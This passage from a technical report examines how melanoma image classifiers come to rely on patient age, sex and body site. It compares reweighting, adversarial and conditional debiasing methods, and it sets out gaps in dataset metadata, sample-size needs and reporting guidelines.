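Discarding 3,446 images of men at random leaves the odds ratio unchanged, because it removes malignant and benign images in proportion. Discarding 504 malignant images of men instead brings the ratio to 1. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, describe this kind of balancing as the obvious strategy when a disease is more common in one group.

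Reweighting has the same effect without discarding anything. During training, the program multiplies the penalty for each image by

weight = 1 / (probability of the image's label, given the patient's age, sex and site)

In the 2020 challenge set, melanomas make up 4.0% of the lesions on the head or neck, so each melanoma there gets a weight of 25 and each benign lesion a weight of 1.04. On the torso, where the share is 1.5%, the weights are 66 and 1.02. Melanomas then account for half the total weight at each site, so site alone no longer predicts the label.

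Reweighting also makes the classifier easier to correct at a new clinic. If the weights give melanoma even odds in every group of age, sex and site, and the group can be identified from the image, the classifier's odds should equal the likelihood ratio of the image. The clinic can multiply this ratio by its own odds of melanoma for patients in that group.

Rare groups make weighting difficult. Only five of the 375 lesions on palms and soles in the 2020 set are melanomas, so each would get a weight of 75, and one mislabelled or unusual photograph could have a large influence on training. Five age groups, two sexes and six sites make 60 combinations, which average fewer than ten melanomas each, and weighting cannot balance a combination that has none.

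Some reweighting methods instead compensate for a shortage of examples. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) gives images more weight if their skin tone is rare in the training data, but the melanoma share at each skin tone stays the same.

### Seven mixes of men and women

Raumanns and colleagues ran the most extensive test of these methods on ISIC images, using a cleaned dataset of 35,884 lesions, 7,074 of them malignant. The labels were malignant and benign, so the malignant class included skin cancers other than melanoma.

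They used linear programming to draw training sets from this pool with as many malignant lesions as possible. Each set had to have a specified ratio of men to women, equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and equal numbers of patients under and over 60 within each sex. For a set with 25% women, for example, they could use at most 2,206 malignant lesions from men, which limited the number from women to 735.

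The seven mixes contained 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% women. Raumanns and colleagues cut all of them to the size of the smallest, 4,412 lesions for training and validation together. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds, each with its own balanced test set, and trained three versions of a ResNet50 on every set:

- **Plain.** The network predicts only whether the lesion is malignant.
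- **With a demographic task.** A second output predicts the patient's sex, and training rewards the network for getting both answers right.
- **Adversarial.** Training penalises features from which a second output can predict sex, as in the 2020 experiment by Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues.

The overall AUC was between 0.79 and 0.85, and none of the three versions was clearly best. All three did better on men than on women when men made up 75% or more of the training set. When women made up 50%, 75% or 95% of it, the plain network did equally well on both sexes. It did better on women only when it had trained on women alone, and that gap was smaller than the one after training on men alone.

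Neither correction reliably improved on this. When women made up 95% of the training set, the adversarial version performed equally on both sexes, but so did the plain one. In other mixes, the adversarial version often favoured men. When the training set contained only women, both corrected versions performed equally on the two sexes, while the plain one did not. The corrections cannot have caused that difference, because training data from one sex contains no sex difference to learn or unlearn. It suggests how much the results can vary for other reasons.

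The design of the training sets may explain why the corrections had so little effect. In every mix, exactly half of the men's lesions and half of the women's were malignant, so a network could not improve its accuracy in training by predicting cancer more often for one sex. The gap in the male-majority sets therefore probably came from a shortage of women's images. It is not clear why a shortage of men's images did less harm.

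Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the added sex task helps by pushing the network towards features that do not depend on sex. This is hard to reconcile with a method that rewards features that identify sex. The network did not learn the sex task very well either. In the balanced mix, its sex output had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the earlier network that predicted only sex. With 5% women, it classified nearly everyone as male.

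Raumanns and colleagues did not make the corresponding measurement for the adversarial version, so the study does not establish whether that version's features contained less information about sex. The adversarial version also ran in different software, with settings chosen for the plain network, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They call the study exploratory and did no significance tests because they had too few runs for stable estimates.

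### Three mixes of ages

The age experiments used five patient brackets: 50 or under, 51–60, 61–70, 71–80 and over 80. The younger mix took 35% of its lesions from the youngest bracket and 5% from the oldest, the older mix reversed these proportions, and the balanced mix took 20% from each bracket. All three had equal numbers of men and women and of malignant and benign lesions.

The youngest bracket had the highest AUC with every age mix and in all three versions of the network, and the AUC generally fell with age. For patients aged 71 to 80, the plain network and the one with a demographic task did better when trained on the balanced mix than on the younger mix, but balancing did not remove the decline. The older mix is harder to compare with the others because it had 2,348 training images, against 4,740 in the younger mix.

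After balanced training, the network's age predictions were off by an average of 13.4 years. If patients in the youngest bracket were about 40 on average, guessing the same age in the late sixties for every patient would have given a similar error. The predictions tended to rise with true age (correlation 0.43), so the network had learned something about age, but not enough to predict a patient's age accurately.

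Raumanns and colleagues attribute the decline to older skin, where wrinkles, pigment changes and blood vessels can hide the signs of cancer. They also mention that in the youngest bracket, malignant lesions came mostly from patients near 50, while benign ones came from the whole age range. A network could therefore score well in that bracket partly by distinguishing children and young adults from people in their forties. If half the benign lesions came from patients under 30 and all the malignant ones from older patients, a score that only separated those two age groups would have an AUC of 0.75.

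### Results on Brazilian and Italian images

The researchers then tested the networks, without further training, on 1,179 biopsied lesions from the Brazilian smartphone collection and 1,011 dermoscopic cases from an Italian atlas. The AUC fell on both sets, more so on the smartphone images. The atlas does not give ages, but on the smartphone images the youngest age bracket again had the best results.

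The differences between the sexes were smaller on the atlas than on the ISIC test images. After training on mostly female sets, the adversarial network did better on women than on men in both external collections, although it had not done so on ISIC images with 95% women. A correction that equalises performance on one dataset may therefore fail to do so on another. Petersen and colleagues point out that this applies to any method that makes features independent of a group, because the independence depends on both the network and the dataset.

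### Why the age result reversed

In the 2020 experiment on the 2017 challenge data, the AUC was higher for patients aged 60 or over (0.84) than for younger patients (0.76). Raumanns and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2020 experiment, used a similar adversarial method and found the opposite. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

The difference in labels may matter most. The 2017 task was to separate melanoma from nevi and seborrheic keratoses. Older patients have more keratoses, so if these were easier than nevi for the network to distinguish from melanoma, its AUC would rise with age. In the newer experiment, the malignant class also included cancers such as basal cell carcinoma, and the benign class was broader too, so the network had to separate a wider range of lesions in older patients.

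The 2020 experiment also grouped ages differently, putting all patients under 60 together. The newer one had a separate group for patients up to 50, and the uneven spread of ages within that group can raise the AUC. Splitting the newer results at 60 would show whether the reversal holds with the same age groups.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the 2017 test set had only 302 images from patients under 60. If 35 of them were melanomas, the margin of error on the AUC of 0.76 would be about ±0.10. Neither experiment is strong evidence that classifiers in general do better on younger or on older patients.

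### What complete removal costs

Standard adversarial training aims for features that contain no information about the chosen variable. If it succeeds, the scores have the same distribution in every group, so the classifier flags the same share of lesions in each. Petersen and colleagues explain that such a classifier must make mistakes when the disease is more common in one group than another. For two groups, the error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

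In the 2020 challenge set, a perfect classifier would flag 74 of the 1,855 lesions on the head or neck (4.0%) and 257 of the 16,845 on the torso (1.5%). To flag equal shares at both sites, it would have to miss 46 of the 74 melanomas on the head or neck, wrongly flag 415 benign lesions on the torso, or do some of both. The error rates at the two sites would add up to only 2.5 percentage points, but melanoma is so rare in this set that the errors could include most of the melanomas on the head or neck.

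Balancing the melanoma share in each group removes this conflict, but the network can still lose information about the disease. Keratoses are typical of older skin, so the features that identify a keratosis also predict age. Penalising a network for predicting age would push it to discard these features, although they help it recognise a benign lesion. Applying the penalty only to images without melanoma, as Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues did, does not protect the features that separate keratoses from nevi.

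Artefacts such as rulers and ink marks are safer targets because they are not part of the disease. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, trained melanoma classifiers to ignore surgical markings, rulers and differences between imaging instruments. They report that the methods notably reduced all three biases, and that training classifiers to ignore instrument differences improved performance on other data. Age cannot be treated the same way, because some age-related changes in the image help with diagnosis.

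### Removing only what the diagnosis does not explain

A less drastic aim is to make the features independent of age among melanomas and, separately, among benign lesions. The tests of 23 classifier outputs described earlier used this criterion to detect a dependence on age, and Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) based a training method on it in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*.

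In the earlier example of a clinic with 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, 80 of the melanoma patients and 30 of the nevus patients were over 60. A perfect classifier would flag 73% of the older patients and 22% of the younger ones, so it would fail a test of full independence. It would pass the conditional test, because it flags every melanoma and no nevi in either age group.

The paper proves this for the case in which all the relations are linear. Let *S* be the true sign of disease and *B* the unwanted variable, which in the biased training data equals *aS* plus an unrelated part. A perfect classifier's output is *cS*. Its covariance with *B*, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, is

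covariance = *a* × *c* × variance of *S*

This covariance is zero only if the data are unbiased (*a* = 0), every image has the same sign (no variance), or the output does not depend on the sign (*c* = 0). Penalising it therefore pushes the network towards ignoring the disease. The label is also a multiple of *S*, so once the label is fixed, the perfect output cannot vary with *B*, and the conditional penalty is zero.

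Reimers and colleagues tested the conditional method by training networks to recognise shapes in artificial images. Every cross was green and every square violet in the training images, but colour was unrelated to shape in the test images. Over 100 runs, an ordinary network was right 81.9% of the time, four existing adversarial methods between 73.6% and 77.1%, and three versions of the conditional method between 84.0% and 85.4%.

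The gains were smaller on photographs of cats and dogs. When 90% of the dogs and 10% of the cats in the training set had dark fur, accuracy on an unbiased test set was 77.3% for an ordinary network and 79.1% for the conditional method. The existing methods again did worse than the ordinary network. In the artificial experiment, the researchers used an unbiased validation set to choose each method's settings, and a melanoma researcher would first have to build such a set.

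They did not test the method on dermoscopic images. They name skin lesions as a suitable use, but their example of an unwanted variable is the scale that dermatologists sometimes draw beside a suspicious lesion. Their model of bias assumes that the unwanted variable does not itself influence the label. They note that this assumption fails when predicting absence from work, because sex affects absence through pregnancy. The assumption also fails for age, because age affects the risk of melanoma.

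Petersen and colleagues note that conditionally independent scores cannot be well calibrated in every group when the proportion of people with the disease differs between groups. In the New York example, the same strength of evidence in the image meant a 32% chance of melanoma at age 50 and 55% at age 70. A conditionally independent classifier would have to give both images the same score. The clinic could correct the scores afterwards using its own melanoma rate for each age group.

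Differences between patient groups within the same diagnosis are harder to correct. Suppose melanomas in older patients are thicker on average, and thicker melanomas are easier to recognise. To produce features with the same distribution at every age, a network would have to represent thick melanomas in older patients like thinner ones in younger patients. Petersen and colleagues argue that removing group information can therefore require a network to treat similar lesions differently depending on the patient's group, which the removal was meant to prevent.

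### Regressing age out of the features

Shah and colleagues remove a confounder by calculation rather than by training one part of the network against another. Their method, recursive metadata normalisation (R-MDN), is an extra layer that describes each feature as

feature = *b* × age + *d* × diagnosis + remainder

The layer estimates *b* and *d* by linear regression and subtracts only *b* × age. The hypothetical feature below shows why the equation must include the diagnosis.

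| Lesion | Age | Feature | After regression on age alone | After regression on age and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 30 | 0.6 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Nevus | 50 | 1.0 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Melanoma | 50 | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Melanoma | 70 | 2.4 | −0.75 | 1 |

In a simple example, a feature rises by 0.02 for each year of age and by 1 for melanoma. Because the melanoma patients are older, regressing the feature on age alone attributes part of the effect of melanoma to age and gives a slope of 0.045. Subtracting this estimated age effect leaves a melanoma and a nevus with the same value. Including diagnosis in the regression gives the correct slope of 0.02, so the two classes still differ after the age effect is subtracted.

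The layer is recursive, meaning it updates its estimates with each new batch of images, so it doesn't need the whole dataset at the start. It needs an age for every image it corrects, which a clinic would have to supply.

Shah and colleagues tested the layer on the seven diagnoses in HAM10000. They trained a vision transformer, a type of image network, in five stages, with mostly young patients in the early stages and older patients in the later ones. They measured the dependence between features and age by squared distance correlation, which is 0 when the two are independent. Forward transfer measures how well the network does on a stage before training on that stage.

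| Method | Accuracy | Dependence on age | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 0.086 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training | 72.5% | 0.054 | 0.56 |
| R-MDN near the output only | 69.2% | 0.048 | 0.40 |
| R-MDN in every block as well | 52.9% | 0.074 | 0.34 |
| PackNet | 68.5% | 0.047 | 0.50 |

R-MDN near the output nearly halved the dependence on age but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It also improved results on earlier training stages more than ordinary training did, but that gain varied so much between stages that it may not be real. Its forward transfer was worse, although a classifier that relied less on age should cope better with patients of a new age.

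PackNet is a method for keeping a network from forgetting earlier training, and it does not account for age. It still reduced the dependence as much as R-MDN did, so a weaker dependence does not necessarily come from correcting for age. The accuracies are also modest, since a classifier that always answered "nevus" would be right for about two thirds of the images in HAM10000.

Shah and colleagues argue that a model can gain accuracy by using the confounder without being a better model. They may be right, but they did not test the networks on skin images in which age was unrelated to the diagnosis, so the networks could equally have lost accuracy because they lost information about the disease.

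### Narrower gaps and worse results

A method can narrow the gap between groups by lowering performance on the best group. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a set of mammograms, a set of ordinary skin photographs and HAM10000, where the task was to tell malignant from benign lesions and patients were grouped by sex, age or both. The table gives averages over all three datasets, and five of the seven groupings come from HAM10000.

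| Method | Overall AUC | AUC of the worst group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.105 |
| Reweighting each group's errors (FIS) | 0.881 | 0.821 | 0.102 |
| Reducing dependence on the group (FaMI) | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.095 |
| Training for stable solutions (SWAD) | 0.887 | 0.834 | 0.091 |
| Combining group specialists (FairDi) | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.082 |

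FaMI, the method closest to adversarial removal, narrowed the gap by 0.01 but lowered the AUC of the worst group by the same amount, so on average it helped no group. SWAD, which does not use the patients' groups, looks for network weights that still work well when changed slightly. It improved all three measures.

FairDi trains a separate expert model for each group, then uses them all to train a single network. It did even better when Masroor and colleagues replaced the demographic groups with clusters of similar-looking images. The worst group's AUC rose to 0.869 and the gap fell to 0.067. The clusters matched age and sex only weakly, but the share of malignant images per cluster ranged from 0% to 66%. On these averages, methods that improve the classifier for everyone did better than methods that hide the group from it, but the averages do not show how any of the methods would perform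 at a new clinic.

### Methods tested on anatomical site

Much less work covers anatomical site. *Muffin* (2023) describes a framework that combines existing models to reduce unfairness on several variables at once, and it mainly targets age and site in the 2019 ISIC set. Before any correction, accuracy differed by up to 45 percentage points between sites and 36 between age groups, but by only about 3 between men and women. The network with the smallest gap by site did not have the smallest gap by age. Accuracy also depends on the mix of diagnoses at each site, so the gaps do not measure how much the networks relied on site.

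Chamarthi and colleagues report results for individual anatomical sites using their eight adaptation methods, which make the features of unlabelled images from another group resemble those of the training images. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. Random scoring would give an area about equal to the proportion of images that show melanoma.

| Test group, over 30 | Melanoma share | Without adaptation | With the eight methods |
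|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, head/neck | 45% | 0.69 | 0.77–0.83 |
| HAM10000, palms/soles | 7% | 0.37 | 0.47–0.65 |
| BCN20000, head/neck | 66% | 0.73 | 0.78–0.87 |
| BCN20000, palms/soles | 65% | 0.77 | 0.81–0.86 |
| MSK, head/neck | 60% | 0.68 | 0.69–0.73 |

Every method improved the result in each of these groups. These gains are consistent with the argument against complete removal, even though melanomas make up 10% of the training lesions and 45% of the head or neck lesions in HAM10000. The argument limits how good a classifier with fully matched features can be, and the original classifier was well below that limit. The methods also match the features only approximately. The gain on palms and soles in HAM10000 is uncertain because that group has only 15 melanomas.

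These experiments did not test whether training can remove a learned link between anatomical site and melanoma, because a classifier trained only on body lesions had no such link to remove.

Removing all information about the confounder from the network's features would be a particularly poor choice for site, because the network could then not tell a sole from a back and apply the signs of melanoma specific to each. Reweighting would remove the difference in melanoma share between the two sites and still let the network learn which signs matter at each.

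## What datasets and studies report about their patients

Readers can judge whether a melanoma classifier relies on age, sex or body site only if a study describes its patients and reports results by age, sex and site. Published studies often omit one or both. Many public images lack these patient details, and even where records are complete, some groups include too few melanomas to give reliable results.

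### Surveys of published papers

Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues surveyed the 2018 proceedings of MICCAI, a conference on medical image analysis, and found 65 papers on diagnosing disease or detecting abnormalities. Only 12 gave the patients' age or sex, and 10 of those were about brain imaging. Three papers, on glaucoma, brain malformations and Alzheimer's disease, examined or discussed their results in relation to these variables.

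*Artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms for early detection of skin cancer* (Jones, Matin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 272 studies, 58% of which used ISIC images. It found that patient demographics were reported inconsistently, even for the large, popular datasets. It also found that about three quarters of the studies described their statistics inadequately, for example by giving no measure of uncertainty.

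*Determining the clinical applicability of machine learning models through assessment of reporting* (2023) covered 114 studies, 57% of which used the ISIC archive. One study reported performance across all skin types, but its 3,756 test images included only nine of the lightest type and one of the darkest. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026) summarised 37 reviews and found that results by skin type were still rare. One of those reviews covered 22 studies in which at least a tenth of the training data came from people with darker skin, and none of them gave results by skin type.

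These reviews counted results by skin type, not by age, sex or body site. A neighbouring field gives a rough upper limit for age and sex. Of the 68 studies in *Applications of artificial intelligence in rare skin diseases*, 18 reported the participants' age and 13 their sex, so at most 18 could have given results by age and at most 13 by sex.

### Facts missing from public datasets

*Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) covers 21 open datasets with 106,950 images in total, more than half of them from the ISIC archive.

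| Recorded fact | Images that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 82,848 | 77.5% |
| Age | 81,662 | 76.4% |
| Body site | 79,561 | 74.4% |
| Fitzpatrick skin type | 2,236 | 2.1% |
| Ethnicity | 1,415 | 1.3% |

The share of images with missing patient data varies between datasets. In HAM10000, only 57 of the 10,015 images lack an age, according to *Design and validation of a new machine-learning-based diagnostic tool*. In the 2017 challenge data, 256 of the 2,000 training images (13%) lack an age, a sex or both, and Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues had to leave them out.

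Leaving out images with no recorded age can create a new bias. Suppose a clinic has images of 50 melanomas and 950 nevi, and it recorded the patient's age for every melanoma but not for 450 of the nevi that it only monitored. Dropping the images without an age raises the melanoma share from 5% to 9%. If most of the monitored patients were young, it also changes the link between age and melanoma.

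Wen and colleagues found inclusion or exclusion criteria for 12 of the 21 datasets and patient counts for only eight. Without the criteria, a reader cannot tell whether a dataset has a high share of melanomas among older patients because of their risk or because of how the clinic chose cases.

In 2021, the public could not see the diagnoses for 20,220 images in the test sets of ongoing ISIC challenges. Hiding them prevents cheating, but it also stopped outside researchers from calculating results by group on those images.

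### Defects in the records that exist

The site codes in HAM10000 overlap. *Design and validation of a new machine-learning-based diagnostic tool* counts 2,192 images of the back, 1,022 of the abdomen and 1,404 of the "trunk". The trunk includes both the back and the abdomen, so it is impossible to tell from the code how many of the 1,404 images show the back.

ISIC's older general field avoids this overlap but has no code for nails, so it can hide a classifier's serious weakness at that site. Moleanalyzer Pro's sensitivity was 83% for palms and soles and 53% for nails, but a study that pooled these results would report 68%.

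When ages are rounded to the nearest five years, as in the 2017 challenge data, a group labelled "60 and over" includes some patients aged 58 and 59. This matters little because melanoma risk changes slowly with age. Wide age groups are a bigger problem, because a classifier can still benefit from age differences within a group that runs from childhood to 59.

The metadata for the 2019 ISIC training set include a lesion identifier but no patient identifier, and Cassidy and colleagues found that 2,084 of the 25,331 images lack even the lesion identifier. The other 23,247 images show 11,848 lesions, an average of about two images per lesion. If a lesion has two images and a random 80/20 split puts one in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set.

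The 2020 training set does identify patients, and it has about 16 images per patient. A random split by image would put images of almost every test patient in the training split too. This would inflate measured performance, perhaps by different amounts for different groups. If doctors photograph older patients' lesions more often, a classifier will seem to work better on older patients than it does.

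Papers can also report the number of images as the number of patients. *Design and validation of a new machine-learning-based diagnostic tool* describes HAM10000 as having 10,015 participants, but that is its number of images.

Cassidy and colleagues found that the 2019 training set contains reduced-size copies of 594 of the 600 test images from the 2017 challenge. Training on the 2019 set therefore exposes a classifier to copies of 99% of the 2017 test images, and its results on that test would be misleading for both sexes and all ages.

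A program that looks for identical files misses these copies because resizing changes the file. Cassidy and colleagues found them by matching the ISIC numbers in the file names. They also ran four image-comparison methods on randomly chosen training images for up to 72 hours, but found only false matches. Copies that were both resized and renamed could therefore remain.

### How many melanomas a group needs

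The 2020 training set contains only five palm and sole melanomas, too few to measure a classifier's sensitivity there precisely. A classifier that finds four of the five has a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 99%. Even if it finds all five, the interval runs from 48% to 100%.

A standard approximation gives the number of melanomas needed for a chosen margin of error:

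melanomas needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

| True sensitivity | Melanomas for ±10 points | Melanomas for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

The approximation slightly understates the uncertainty. When sensitivity is high, exact intervals extend further below the estimate than above it, and at 80% sensitivity, keeping both limits within 10 points of the estimate takes about 90 melanomas. Even 62 melanomas on palms and soles would require a dataset of about 411,000 images at the rate in the 2020 training set.

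BCN20000 has 192 images of melanomas on the palms and soles of patients over 30. At the collection's average of more than three images per lesion, these would show fewer than 64 different melanomas.

Comparing a classifier's sensitivity between two groups takes more melanomas than measuring it in one. A researcher needs about 200 melanomas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 90%. In the 2020 training set, the torso is the only anatomical site with that many.

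Benign lesions are more plentiful, but many come from the same patients. If a classifier wrongly flags one mole on a patient with sun-damaged skin, it is more likely to flag the patient's other moles. The usual correction is

effective number = lesions / (1 + (lesions per patient − 1) × correlation)

where the correlation measures how similar the classifier's errors are within a patient. With 16 lesions from each of 100 patients and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,600 lesions are worth only 640 independent ones. A researcher without patient identifiers cannot make this correction and will report intervals that are too narrow.

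Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a classifier works equally well for everyone, a researcher who makes 13 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 49% chance of finding at least one significant difference. This is a reason to choose the groups before seeing the results. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends this for studies of skin tone, and also recommends reporting intervals for each group and including enough cases from special body sites.

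### What guidelines and regulators ask for

The main reporting guideline for this field is CLEAR Derm, which 19 members of ISIC's AI working group published in *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, 2021). The guideline's text is stricter than its 25-item checklist.

| Information | Text of CLEAR Derm | Checklist |
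|---|---|---|
| Sex of patients | Listed among the metadata to describe | Named |
| Age of patients | Listed among the metadata to describe | Not named |
| Body site | Listed among the metadata to describe | Named only as an image artefact in photography |
| Diagnoses by age, sex and ethnicity in the test data | Researchers should describe them clearly | "Class distribution and balance" |
| Performance by demographic group | "If possible" | "Bias assessment" |

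The request for diagnoses by age and sex is the most useful for detecting confounding, because readers can use those counts to check whether either variable predicts melanoma in the test set. A researcher who uses only the checklist could report the total number of melanomas without breaking it down by age or sex and consider the item complete.

In *Artificial intelligence for the classification of pigmented skin lesions*, Liu, Primiero and colleagues (2022) scored studies that included people with darker skin against the CLEAR Derm checklist. Patient-level metadata, class distribution and the use of an external test set were among the items the studies covered worst.

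TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for medical prediction models, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups, such as sociodemographic ones. Researchers decide which subgroups are key, so a melanoma study can follow the guideline without reporting results by body site.

Device rules also give manufacturers some discretion over what they report. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers of AI devices analyse performance in demographic subgroups, but such guidance is not binding. The European Union's AI Act requires the instructions for high-risk systems to give performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". Ingvar, Oloruntoba and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum labelling requirements for dermatology artificial intelligence-based Software as Medical Device (SaMD)*, noted that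 dermatology AI devices had no clear minimum labelling requirements. A doctor who buys one may therefore be unable to find out how many melanomas on palms and soles the manufacturer tested it on.

### A results table that exposes the confounding

For the Brazilian smartphone images, Raumanns and colleagues report the number of malignant and benign lesions for each sex in five age brackets. From these counts, a reader can calculate that a score based only on age bracket would have an AUC of 0.54, so age could add little to a classifier's result on these images. The counts also show that some groups are too small for precise estimates. Only 17 benign lesions come from men over 80, and a classifier that correctly labeled 14 of them as benign would have a specificity of 82% in that group, with a confidence interval from 57% to 96%.

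The example below, in which all numbers are invented, adds a classifier's results to such counts. The classifier uses the same threshold for every patient, and a patient with lesions at several sites counts once for each site.

| Group | Patients | Melanomas | Benign lesions | Melanoma share | AUC | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,240 | 300 | 1,700 | 15% | 0.94 | 87% (83–91%) | 85% |
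| Under 50 | 480 | 30 | 770 | 4% | 0.91 | 60% (41–77%) | 95% |
| 50–69 | 430 | 110 | 590 | 16% | 0.92 | 85% (77–91%) | 83% |
| 70 and over | 300 | 150 | 310 | 33% | 0.92 | 94% (89–97%) | 65% |
| Age not recorded | 30 | 10 | 30 | 25% | Too few | 80% (44–97%) | 73% |
| Women | 640 | 131 | 882 | 13% | 0.93 | 85% (78–91%) | 85% |
| Men | 600 | 169 | 818 | 17% | 0.94 | 88% (82–93%) | 84% |
| Head/neck | 190 | 75 | 140 | 35% | 0.92 | 95% (87–99%) | 63% |
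| Torso | 690 | 120 | 900 | 12% | 0.94 | 85% (77–91%) | 88% |
| Arms and legs | 520 | 95 | 610 | 13% | 0.93 | 84% (75–91%) | 86% |
| Palms/soles | 31 | 5 | 30 | 14% | Too few | 80% (28–99%) | 87% |
| Other or not recorded | 24 | 5 | 20 | 20% | Too few | 80% (28–99%) | 80% |

In the age rows, the share of melanomas rises so steeply with age that a score based on the three age groups alone would have an AUC of 0.73. The classifier ranks lesions about equally well within each age group, but from the youngest group to the oldest, its sensitivity rises from 60% to 94% and its specificity falls from 95% to 65%. This is the pattern expected if the classifier gives all older patients higher scores.

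The mix of benign lesions could also explain the fall in specificity. A second specificity column, for nevi alone, would test this. If specificity on nevi also fell from 95% to 65%, the mix could not be the cause.

The head and neck row has the same pattern as the oldest age group, possibly because many of these lesions come from older patients. Splitting the row by age would test this, but each of the three age groups would have only 25 melanomas on average. The table also doesn't show how age, sex and site overlap, so readers can't use it to calculate the AUC of a score based on all three. The researcher would have to calculate that AUC and report it beside the classifier's.

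A second table in the same format, from a clinic where melanoma is less strongly linked to age, would provide a further test. If the classifier gives older patients higher scores there too, its AUC for all patients should fall even if its AUC within each age group stays the same.
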